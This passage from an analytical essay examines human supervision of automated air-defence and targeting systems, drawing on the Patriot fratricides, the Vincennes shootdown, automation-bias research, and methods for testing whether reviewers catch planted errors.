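The experiment didn't test missed alarms, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. They also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

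### Did cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians showed algorithm aversion at about the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). They conclude that whatever made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice didn't make them more willing to follow correct advice.

The trial counts cast doubt on this. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 trials, but only about 258 of the 516 had correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly nine times in ten. A cadet can reject correct advice only after first giving a wrong answer, and people who got 77% of the harder practice rounds right are unlikely to have been wrong that often. The count seems to include every trial in which a cadet received correct advice and didn't switch, even if the cadet's first answer already agreed with it.

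If cadets did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials. In that case, at most 11% of the 516 trials could be real cases of aversion. The same calculation gives 24% for civilians. Time pressure probably raised both limits, and the true rates could be similar or very different. We can't tell from the published figures whether cadets were better at accepting good advice, or whether aversion was more common than automation bias.

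The same reasoning makes the cadets look better when the advice was wrong. People whose first answer was already wrong couldn't switch to the wrong answer. In trials that began with a right answer, cadets would have switched to the wrong one on bad advice about 10% of the time, and civilians about 35%.

Teaching supervisors to doubt the machine could increase their aversion to its advice, so that aversion should be measured properly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

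### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier survey suggests that some familiarity with AI can make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each participant's background in AI using what the participant had heard about it, their experience with software, and their answers to two quiz questions.

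People with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve includes both good and bad changes to answers, but a separate analysis suggests that knowledge of AI improved people's judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half the changes made by those with the weakest AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the strongest.

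The results at the top of the scale come from few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully, and about three-quarters scored below 0.31 on the index. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed instead of teaching anyone, so the curve can't show what effect a course would have. RealKM (2025) describes research in which higher AI literacy was associated with overestimating one's own performance.

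A short general course on AI therefore seems a doubtful remedy, since it might move a complete novice to the middle of the curve. Skill at the task itself seems more promising. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice only 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. Junior officers may welcome instruction on how a particular system reaches its decisions, because Galliott and Wyatt found that they cared less about ease of use than about reliable, transparent decision-making and the ability to monitor the system. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors, and they recommend changes to design and procedures alongside training.

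### Why rote drills fail

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for its rote drills. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that drills suit tasks with a fixed sequence, such as setting up a battery, which a crew can learn to do quickly and correctly through repetition. In an air battle, the crew must work out the next step from what is happening, and several routes can lead to a good result. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still not know how to fight the battle.

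A simple drill also teaches crews to trust the display, because the symbol for a hostile missile always means a hostile missile and the instructor rewards a fast response. When the computer mislabels a friendly jet as a hostile missile in wartime, the screen looks just as it did in the drill, so a well-drilled crew may fire sooner than a badly drilled one. Hawley considers crews trained this way to be as "brittle" as Patriot's firing logic. He writes that before 2003 the Army treated successful drills as evidence that a crew was ready for duty.

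Adding the 2003 incidents to the syllabus only partly solves this. Trainees soon learn to recognise the exercise with the silent transponder and give the expected answer. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start playing to win the exercise. Hawley and colleagues still want crews to master the routine first, since someone struggling with the controls will have little attention left for a doubtful track.

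### What crews should practise

Supervisors need to know how their particular machine fails. Drawing on research by John Lee and Katrina See, Hawley and colleagues say training should cover how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which situations make them more likely. Testers must find this out first by pushing the system until it fails, and commanders must be willing to tell crews the results.

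Suppose tests show that a computer labels one in 50 friendly jets as radar-homing missiles, mostly when a jet descends steeply and its transponder does not reply. An instructor can explain that the label depends on the flight path and the missing reply, and that the error is most likely near an air base when aircraft are returning. Trainees can then practise asking what evidence the computer used, what the object would do in the next few seconds if it were a jet, and who would know whether a flight is due. They also need to learn which of these questions they can answer in the time left.

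In some exercises the doubtful track should turn out to be a real missile. If every strange track in training is a friendly jet, crews will learn to hold fire whenever something looks odd, and the instructors will have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. Exercises should also include cases that remain ambiguous until the deadline, so that crews practise deciding with incomplete evidence.

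An instructor then needs to explain why each decision was good or bad. Otherwise, a crew that holds fire on a hunch and happens to save a jet may conclude that hunches work. Hawley and colleagues observed that much of the training in Army units was closer to free play, in which soldiers ran scenarios without close supervision or useful feedback. They want instructors who have recent experience of the job and can also teach, since a good operator isn't necessarily a good teacher.

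Some evidence suggests that warning people about a machine's faults helps. Hawley and colleagues cite work by Christopher Wickens and others, who found that people could manage imperfect automation if they knew in advance how it went wrong. They also found that a machine that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than no machine. But Hawley and colleagues weren't sure that even well-prepared crews could adjust their trust from one situation to the next, and called for more experiments. Commanders can plant errors in later exercises to find out whether their own crews can adjust their trust this way.

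### Why better machines need more practice

A modest gain in reliability can add years to the time a supervisor needs to learn what the machine's failures look like. Suppose a supervisor deals with 500 hostile labels a year, always finds out later which were wrong, and needs to see 20 wrong ones to recognise the pattern:

| Labels that are correct | Wrong labels seen in a year | Time needed to see 20 |
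|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | About 5 months |
| 99% | 5 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 40 years |

A supervisor of the first machine could learn on the job. At 99.9%, almost all the examples have to come from training, because the supervisor will probably leave the post before seeing two real ones.

High reliability also makes people check less. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point experiment couldn't test for this, because the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. Cadets who resisted such unreliable advice might still trust a machine that had been right all month.

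A more reliable machine may be safer overall even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong and the supervisor catches 60% of them, four errors get through. If only one is wrong and the catch rate falls to 10%, an average of 0.9 get through. But a smaller improvement could make things worse. With five wrong labels and the same 10% catch rate, an average of 4.5 errors get through, slightly more than before the upgrade. An army that cuts training to pay for better software could lose the benefit this way.

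### The limits of simulators

If real failures are rare, supervisors must encounter most of them in a simulator. But engineers can't simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and even when they can predict a fault, they may not know how the whole system would behave if it happened. Hawley considers extreme situations the hardest to train for, although skilled people are most needed in them. Near misses are a good source of new exercises, and organisations with strong safety records, such as air traffic control centres, study them closely for signs of wider problems.

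Trainees also know they are in a simulator, so they expect something to go wrong during an hour's exercise, whereas a crew on duty may have watched an uneventful screen for weeks. Unannounced exercises during ordinary shifts could reproduce some of that boredom, but they would need safeguards against anyone mistaking a real attack for a test or a test for a real attack.

Practising on the real, fully automated equipment also makes it harder to build skill gradually. On older systems, trainees could start with simple manual tasks and work up to hard ones. An automated system does the simple tasks itself, so a novice may go straight from watching to handling an emergency. Hawley and colleagues ask whether crews should first learn with less automation, but they leave the question open. Trainers could try this by hiding the computer's label until trainees have identified the track themselves,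 much as the West Point experiment did.

### Time in post

This training takes longer than the US Army has usually allowed. Hawley and colleagues cite Donald Norman's estimate that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. In 2006, an American officer could qualify to supervise Patriot engagements after about eight months, including as little as four in a unit. Enlisted operators took about nine months to qualify, and more than half of their initial 19-week course covered maintenance.

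Israeli officers needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify for the equivalent Patriot job. They took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify to work alone. They spent four months at an academy, with about two instructors for each student, and then two to three years as apprentices. A controller who moved to another centre had to repeat the on-the-job training, because the skill included knowing the local airspace.

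Eight months of training is so far below the other figures that the Army should probably have to show that it is enough. The comparisons don't show that longer training prevents mistaken shots, because Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the different crews. Nor do they claim that Israel or the air traffic service has found the right length.

Even a long course achieves little if the Army soon moves people to other jobs, as it did with Patriot crews. Suppose an operator takes 24 months to become proficient. If the Army moves everyone after 30 months, each operator is proficient for only the last six, so on a typical day about one operator in five is proficient. Keeping people for 60 months would raise the share to three in five with the same training.

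The Army already has a career path that avoids this problem. Its warrant officer pilots remain specialists and keep flying, while commissioned officers move on to staff and command jobs. Hawley and colleagues want a similar path for air-defence operators. The Army would have fewer qualified crews at first, while trainees served longer apprenticeships, and it would have to offer people a reason to spend years becoming expert at a job that is usually uneventful.

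## Giving the supervisor authority to stop the system

A supervisor who suspects a mistake also needs the authority to stop the attack. On 3 July 1988, an officer aboard the American cruiser USS Vincennes told his captain that the aircraft they were tracking might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard, but about three minutes later he fired two missiles, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard.

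### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder signals throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets those recordings beside the crew's testimony. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles:

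| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, with civilian-mode code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; some recall hearing "F-14" or "F-4" |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule around this time |
| 06:49 | Still climbing | The first radio warning gives 4,000 feet and 303 knots |
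| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, still only code 6760 | The supervisor announces a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters; someone tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship reports an approaching F-14 to headquarters; one officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | Several operators recall a descent; the captain holds fire |
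| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude begin at about 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, 385 knots, climbing | The supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending; the captain fires |

The right-hand column mixes what people said at the time with what they remembered days later, and some of the memories are wrong. Several sailors gave the aircraft's altitude as about 7,800 feet. It was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the altitudes the captain heard were correct until the last minute or so.

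The F-14 label came from a separate device that the identification supervisor used to query transponders. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and for almost 90 seconds he didn't move the device's search area to follow it. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so the code he saw could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The petty officer who coordinated track information queried the airliner again and got only a civilian-mode reply, yet he became convinced it was an F-14.

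The same petty officer then began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the display, or called out only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian jets had flown during a sea battle in April.

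Noise and disruption aboard the ship made errors harder to correct. The internal circuit was so crowded that the crew had to keep switching between two channels. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. The airline schedule should have helped, but the sailor who checked it reported no such flight, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The room was dark, the flight was late, and a time zone change made the schedule harder to interpret.

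Rank had a more complicated effect than a captain overruling his juniors. The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and given the ship's air-warfare post to someone less experienced. The petty officer thought this replacement was a weak leader and took the lead himself. The senior officer beside the captain could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on what the petty officers told him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless he objects, and he was focused on the gunboats. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner apparently said so only once, while the man who was wrong kept repeating his claim.

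The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it wouldn't pass close to his ship. Two of his crew thought it was a regular passenger flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing this. At 06:51 headquarters had put the Sides under the tactical command of the Vincennes, which misidentified the aircraft.

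The crew's version reached Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Fogarty's findings with the first public account, in which Crowe described a plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

People often describe the Vincennes incident as a case where the computer was right and the crew refused to believe it. In their 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim that Aegis had recognised the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off.

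The inquiry confirms only that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge that. Its radar operators couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis did record the civilian-mode code, but Iranian military aircraft used that mode too. An operator following a standing rule applied the label "assumed enemy".

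The shootdown is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the computer gave the crew no correct conclusion to reject. The crew had correct readings that nobody used, and an incorrect label that came partly from trusting a different device. Teaching them to trust the machine might have made them more confident in the F-14 code. Requiring the senior officer to read the altitude off his own console would have addressed the actual mistake.

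It is uncertain whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the track would have been an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and flew straight at a ship in battle. He added that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe was defending a captain who had fired in good faith, but his argument also shows that accurate information may not stop a shot when the rules treat an unidentified aircraft that ignores warnings as a threat.

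### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis to show how two services can give people very different roles in systems with similar capabilities.

Aegis crews automate one function at a time by switching on stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. One rule queries the transponders of aircraft in a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks, such as weather, from the display. A rule called Auto SM picks out threats for a person to engage. Auto-Special fires at anything that meets its set parameters unless someone halts it. Patriot groups these functions into broader modes. Identification is either manual or automatic, and engagement is either semi-automatic or automatic.

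Separate rules let a captain have the computer clear clutter while people still decide on every launch. But they also give a crew more settings to remember, and the Patriot tactical director near Karbala lost track of one.

The services also chose different defaults. In 2002 guidance, the Army told Patriot crews that automatic engagement was the normal way to fight. The Navy had several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on identifying each track, and they could do this by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. On the Vincennes, the captain had written his own battle orders and turned the firing key himself.

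Preferring human decisions doesn't mean preferring to hold fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warns sailors that transponder equipment may well be faulty and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it tells them that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew can distrust its equipment, follow this manual exactly and still shoot down an airliner. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

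Certification in the Army and Navy did not guarantee good supervision. The Army certified Patriot crews largely on their drills. According to Fogarty, the captain of the Vincennes had certified all his watch officers, although one had not completed the formal qualification for the air-warfare post he held that day. A captain who needs to fill a post has a reason to be lenient, whereas an examiner from outside the unit would be freer to refuse. The examiner could also test whether candidates challenge a bad report, as well as whether they know the procedure.

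Two disasters can't show which approach is safer. Researchers discuss these cases because they went wrong, and nobody has published comparable error rates for the two systems. The circumstances also differed. Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles in 2003, while the Vincennes was fighting boats near a busy air route in 1988. Kahn and colleagues note that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed the mistaken shot. A month after they published their comparison, the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a service's rules can give people more or less control over similar equipment, and people with more control can still misuse it.

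### Who should hold engagement authority?

Hawley explains that after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so in his view the rule more or less took Patriot out of the fight.

Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they didn't launch at anything else either. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came that they would have needed to stop. The new rule prevented all launches, including mistaken ones, and nobody learned whether the controllers would have approved necessary launches in time. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held this authority.

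A compromise that required permission to fire at aircraft but let the battery decide about missiles would have allowed both shootdowns in 2003, because the computer had labelled both jets as missiles. The exemption for missiles would have to depend on something a friendly jet can't do, such as fly at a ballistic missile's speed, and the false track near Karbala might have met even that condition.

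Moving authority upwards also helps only if the person higher up knows something the crew doesn't. The captain of the Vincennes told his task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to engage an F-14 and asked whether he agreed. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. According to Fogarty, Less had no usable real-time data link and couldn't verify the crew's reports. His approval therefore added no new evidence to the decision. Air Force controllers who manage the friendly flights are better placed, provided they have current information and can answer in seconds.

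A commander can restrict permission to fire to one officer but let everyone on watch stop an attack. Suppose five people each notice one in five wrong targets, and each mistakenly stops the attack on one in 50 right ones. If they judge independently, together they prevent 67% of attacks on wrong targets and about 10% of attacks on right ones. That is a good trade-off on a quiet day over a busy air route, but in a raid of 12 missiles it means holding fire on about one real missile.

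The five also have to judge independently, which is hard when they share a circuit. Crowe noted that three other members of the watch supported the petty officer's belief that the airliner was descending, and that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently.

### Carrier decks and nuclear submarines

The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers' flight decks. Weick and Sutcliffe describe people who take small failures seriously, distrust simple explanations and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness" and says that Army Patriot units lacked it in 2003 and still lacked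 it in 2017.

On a carrier's deck, a loose tool or a person in the wrong place can destroy an aircraft. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed carrier crews for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They found that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations without permission, and had a duty to stop them on seeing a danger. Superiors might later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they didn't punish mistaken stops and often praised correct ones in public.

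American submariners repeat orders back before acting on them, and expect one another to point out errors regardless of rank, a habit they call "forceful backup". Repeating an order can expose a difference between what someone said and what the machine will do. If the Patriot crew had answered "launchers to ready, system in automatic, it will fire", the tactical director would probably have withdrawn the order.

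Sceptics can reasonably object that combat units can't copy these habits. A carrier crew that stops work usually loses only a few minutes while the waiting aircraft circle, but an air-defence crew that stops may lose the ship. Carrier crews also launch and recover aircraft constantly, so they get the practice that Patriot crews lack. Hawley adds that people find it hard to stay wary for long, and that several of these organisations had to build separate cultures that put them at odds with their parent services. The Navy operated the Vincennes in the same years as its celebrated flight decks, so belonging to the same service evidently isn't enough for a crew to pick up these habits.

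The objection is strong for the last ten seconds before a missile arrives but much weaker for the rest of the job. A headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes can stop as easily as a flight deck can. An air-defence crew can repeat back a change of mode, and a battalion can study its near misses when it has time. High turnover doesn't rule out these habits either, because Rochlin and his colleagues saw them on carriers whose crews changed often.

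The research mostly describes the habits of organisations chosen for their good records, which can't prove that the habits produced the records. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in sufficiently complex systems, some combinations of small failures will cause accidents however good the organisation's culture is. Hawley cites both the research and Perrow. He recommends the habits but expects mistakes like those of 2003 to remain possible.

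### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an arrangement in which a person takes the blame for an accident and so protects the machine and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person blamed is usually the operator nearest the failure, who had limited control over what happened. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

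The Patriot tactical director in the F/A-18 case nearly fits this description. The Army board that recommended reprimanding him thought there was enough evidence after launch to abort the interceptors. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the Armed Forces Journal, he traces their failures to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. The board also criticised developers and users for "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

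But the tactical director gave the order that released the missiles, and someone could have aborted them in flight. How much blame he deserved depends on facts the published accounts leave unclear, such as whether his display showed the firing mode prominently and whether he had ever practised an abort. If he had practised and could see the mode, a reprimand would be easier to defend. Otherwise, it would mostly teach other directors that the Army will punish them for its own omissions.

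The Vincennes inquiry began in a similar way but ended differently. After the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis, but Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the officer beside the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that this officer had not adequately verified what he passed on. Crowe advised against the letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

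Aegis contributed more than the phrase "men not machines" implies. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, and the device that produced the F-14 code didn't automatically follow the aircraft its user had selected. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both. An inquiry can therefore find that equipment worked as designed and also that the design made an error likely. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the operational risks of such weapons are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". That describes the screens well, but it goes too far as an account of the Vincennes, where an officer could have read the right altitude by looking down.

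### What real authority requires

A supervisor has little authority if the only available way to object is to speak and hope. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" couldn't make anyone check, and the civilian-harm advisers at Central Command could advise on a strike but had no compulsory role in approving it. A written order can turn an objection into a pause. Here is an invented one for a ship like the Vincennes:

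> Anyone on watch may call Hold on a track. Nobody may fire at it until the air-warfare officer has read its height, speed and transponder code aloud from his or her own console and the captain has answered the caller. The captain may skip this check only if waiting would leave no time to intercept, and must say so on the recorded circuit. The Navy will not punish anyone for a Hold called in good faith.

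If the officer had called Hold at 06:51, the reading would have been about 7,000 feet with a civilian-mode code. A second reading a minute later would have been 3,000 feet higher. A ten-second check at the moment of launch would have let the airliner come only about one mile closer, but the captain was already near the range at which he thought he had to fire. He might also have fired after hearing the right altitude, for the reasons Crowe gave.

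The promise not to punish matters because people who fire and people who hold back face different risks. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired, and the Navy reprimanded her captain and relieved him of command. Fogarty thought the memory of the Stark had influenced the crew of the Vincennes. The Navy then cleared the captain of the Vincennes, who did fire. An officer who compared the two cases could conclude that a captain was less likely to be punished for firing by mistake than for failing to fire.

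A calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a wrong shot and a missed attacker would kill the same number of people. A supervisor who cares only about lives should hold fire whenever the target is more likely to be harmless than hostile. If the same supervisor expects nine times as much punishment for a wrong hold as for a wrong shot, they minimize their expected punishment by firing whenever the chance that the target is hostile exceeds one in ten. Training can't easily overcome an incentive like this, and the supervisor may not notice its effect.

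Supervisors shouldn't be protected from punishment for every stop, because a crew could then let missiles through to avoid making a decision. The carrier deck offers a workable standard, since superiors review a mistaken stop and may criticise it, but don't punish the sailor. Someone who keeps stopping good shots may need more training or another job. Commanders should also be careful about rewarding speed or the number of targets approved, because this penalises stopping even without a formal rule.

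The supervisor also needs to be able to consult a second person who has different information and will form an opinion without waiting for the supervisor's. The crew of the Sides could have done this if the crew of the Vincennes had asked "What do you think this is?" instead of announcing an F-14. A battery could have a direct line to an air controller, and a targeting cell could have one to an analyst in another building. If nobody will be able to answer in time, the crew should know this before a fight starts so that they don't count on a second opinion.

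Blame should then depend on what each person controlled. In the F/A-18 case, the developers were responsible for an automatic mode that gave crews so few ways to influence it. Commanders were responsible for using launcher standby as a safety catch, trainers for crews who may not have understood the consequences, and the tactical director for an unclear order. Spreading responsibility this widely can result in nobody being held accountable, as happened after the Vincennes. As a precaution, a named person could sign for each of these decisions when making it, including the decision to certify a crew. An inquiry could then ask those people what they knew, and would have less reason to focus only on whoever was at the console.

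## Testing whether the human check works

An officer who certifies a crew to supervise a weapon needs evidence that the crew catches mistakes, but armed forces usually have a signature on each strike, a log of approvals and a record of how often reviewers overrule the software. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised in June 2026 to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A log with a name beside every decision would seem to show that he had kept this promise, even if the people named had barely looked at what they approved.

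A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Two headquarters could each receive 1,000 target nominations and log 998 approvals and two stops. At the first, careful reviewers may have stopped the only two wrong nominations. At the second, 100 nominations may have been wrong and inattentive reviewers happened to stop two of them, so the force attacked 98 wrong targets. The logs don't record how many nominations were wrong, and commanders may never find out, because a strike on the wrong house can look from the air like a strike on the right one.

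In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say it can work through handover, error detection or synergy, and each calls for a different test. To test handover, an examiner can switch off the automation during an exercise and time how long the crew takes to fight without it. To test error detection, the examiner has to know which cases the machine got wrong. To test synergy, the examiner has to run the same cases with people alone, the machine alone and both together, to see whether the combination does better than either alone.

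### Planting known errors

The simplest way to test the human check is to plant errors and see whether analysts catch them. A tester takes past nominations that analysts have already verified at length, alters a few so that they are wrong, and mixes them into an ordinary list. The alterations should resemble mistakes that actually occur in the software's output and records. For an analyst who checks buildings for civilian use, a good planted error is a real school that is still listed as a barracks in its file. A recent image showing the school should be available where the analyst is supposed to look. A few cases should have no such image, to show what the analyst does when the evidence is missing.

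The tester then measures the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong nominations the supervisor stops, and the *false-stop rate*, which is the share of correct ones the supervisor stops. Neither rate means much unless the tester also records the time taken. A test that gives an analyst an hour per building doesn't measure how well the analyst will do with ten minutes per building in the war.

For the same reason, the list should arrive at the pace expected in service, with some of it coming late in a night shift. Errors should also be about as rare as they are in real work, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them, as the West Point cadets may have done.

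In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. These were small civilian workshops, but they suggest that testers should observe how people cope with the pace as well as count the errors they catch.

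### A worked example

Suppose 2% of 1,000 nominations are wrong. The supervisor catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 5% of the rest:

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Approved | 12 | 931 | 943 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

After the review, 12 of the 943 approved nominations are wrong, or 1.3%, down from 2%. The supervisor is clearly doing better than chance, since stopping 57 nominations at random would catch only about one error. But six out of seven stops are mistaken, and most of the errors still get through.

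The test result supports the claim that review removes about four in ten of the wrong nominations, but not the stronger claim that a human is in control. Preventing eight wrongful strikes is well worth an analyst's time. But a listener who hears "in control" will probably assume that the supervisor would normally stop a wrong target, and this one normally doesn't. If engineers reduced the software's error rate from 2% to 1.2%, the force would still make 12 mistakes without a supervisor, and would keep the 49 sound targets. A commander could reply that control lies in deciding where and when to use the software. That may be true, but then the claim of human control should rest on the commander's decisions and not on the analyst's approvals.

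An average catch rate can hide a complete failure to catch one kind of error. For example, a test might include ten targets with wrong coordinates and ten buildings that civilians now use. A supervisor who catches eight of the wrong coordinates and none of the civilian buildings has an overall catch rate of 40%, but doesn't protect schools and clinics. Testers should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

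The harm done by the 49 false stops depends on the weapon. In a planned campaign, a colleague could spend half an hour reviewing each of the 57 stopped nominations, about 29 hours in all, and restore most of the sound ones. An air-defence crew that mistakenly holds fire on one incoming missile in 20 has no chance to reconsider.

### How many errors to plant

A supervisor who catches exactly 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times) of catching 29 in a row. If a supervisor does catch all 29, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 90%. To support a claim of more than 95%, the supervisor has to catch all of 59. The numbers rise if the tester allows one miss:

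| Catch rate to be shown | Errors needed, none missed | Errors needed, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good supervisors will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. Someone who catches 95% of errors will catch all 29 only about 23% of the time, so a fair test needs more errors and some allowance for misses. Small tests also measure weak supervisors' catch rates very imprecisely. Catching eight out of 20, as in the example, is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

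If only 2% of the nominations are wrong, a tester needs 1,450 of them to get 29 errors. At ten minutes each, that is about 242 hours of reviewing, or between four and five shifts for ten people who are busy 70% of the time. The other 1,421 nominations are correct, and they give a good measure of false stops.

These sample sizes assume that the errors are independent and about equally hard to catch. Testing reviewers on twenty-nine outdated school records can show how well they catch that kind of error, but not how well they catch wrong coordinates. If ten reviewers see about three errors each, the result measures the team's overall performance, and one reviewer may be catching no errors at all.

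### What happened in Patriot's tests

Scripted tests are a poor guide to how crews handle surprises. Hawley saw failures recur in Patriot's software tests, especially when events departed from the script, so a crew could have done well in every planned scenario and still been unready for the unexpected cases that make a supervisor necessary. Hawley does not report what share of errors crews caught, so readers cannot tell whether crews had improved since the 2006 tests. Planting a fixed share of unfamiliar errors in every round of testing would have made that comparison possible.

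He also explains why failures in testing lead to so few changes. The Pentagon usually settles detailed requirements, then develops, tests and fields a system in that order, a sequence he calls an "irreversible waterfall". By the time operators fail in a realistic trial, the designers have largely finished. Testers could try the supervisor's job much earlier, using a mock-up of the screen and a list of invented tracks, while it is still easy to move a warning or add 20 seconds.

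### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers built AI tools for battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons to assign to each problem. The experiments covered planning rather than the approval of individual shots, but planners also have to judge what a machine proposes.

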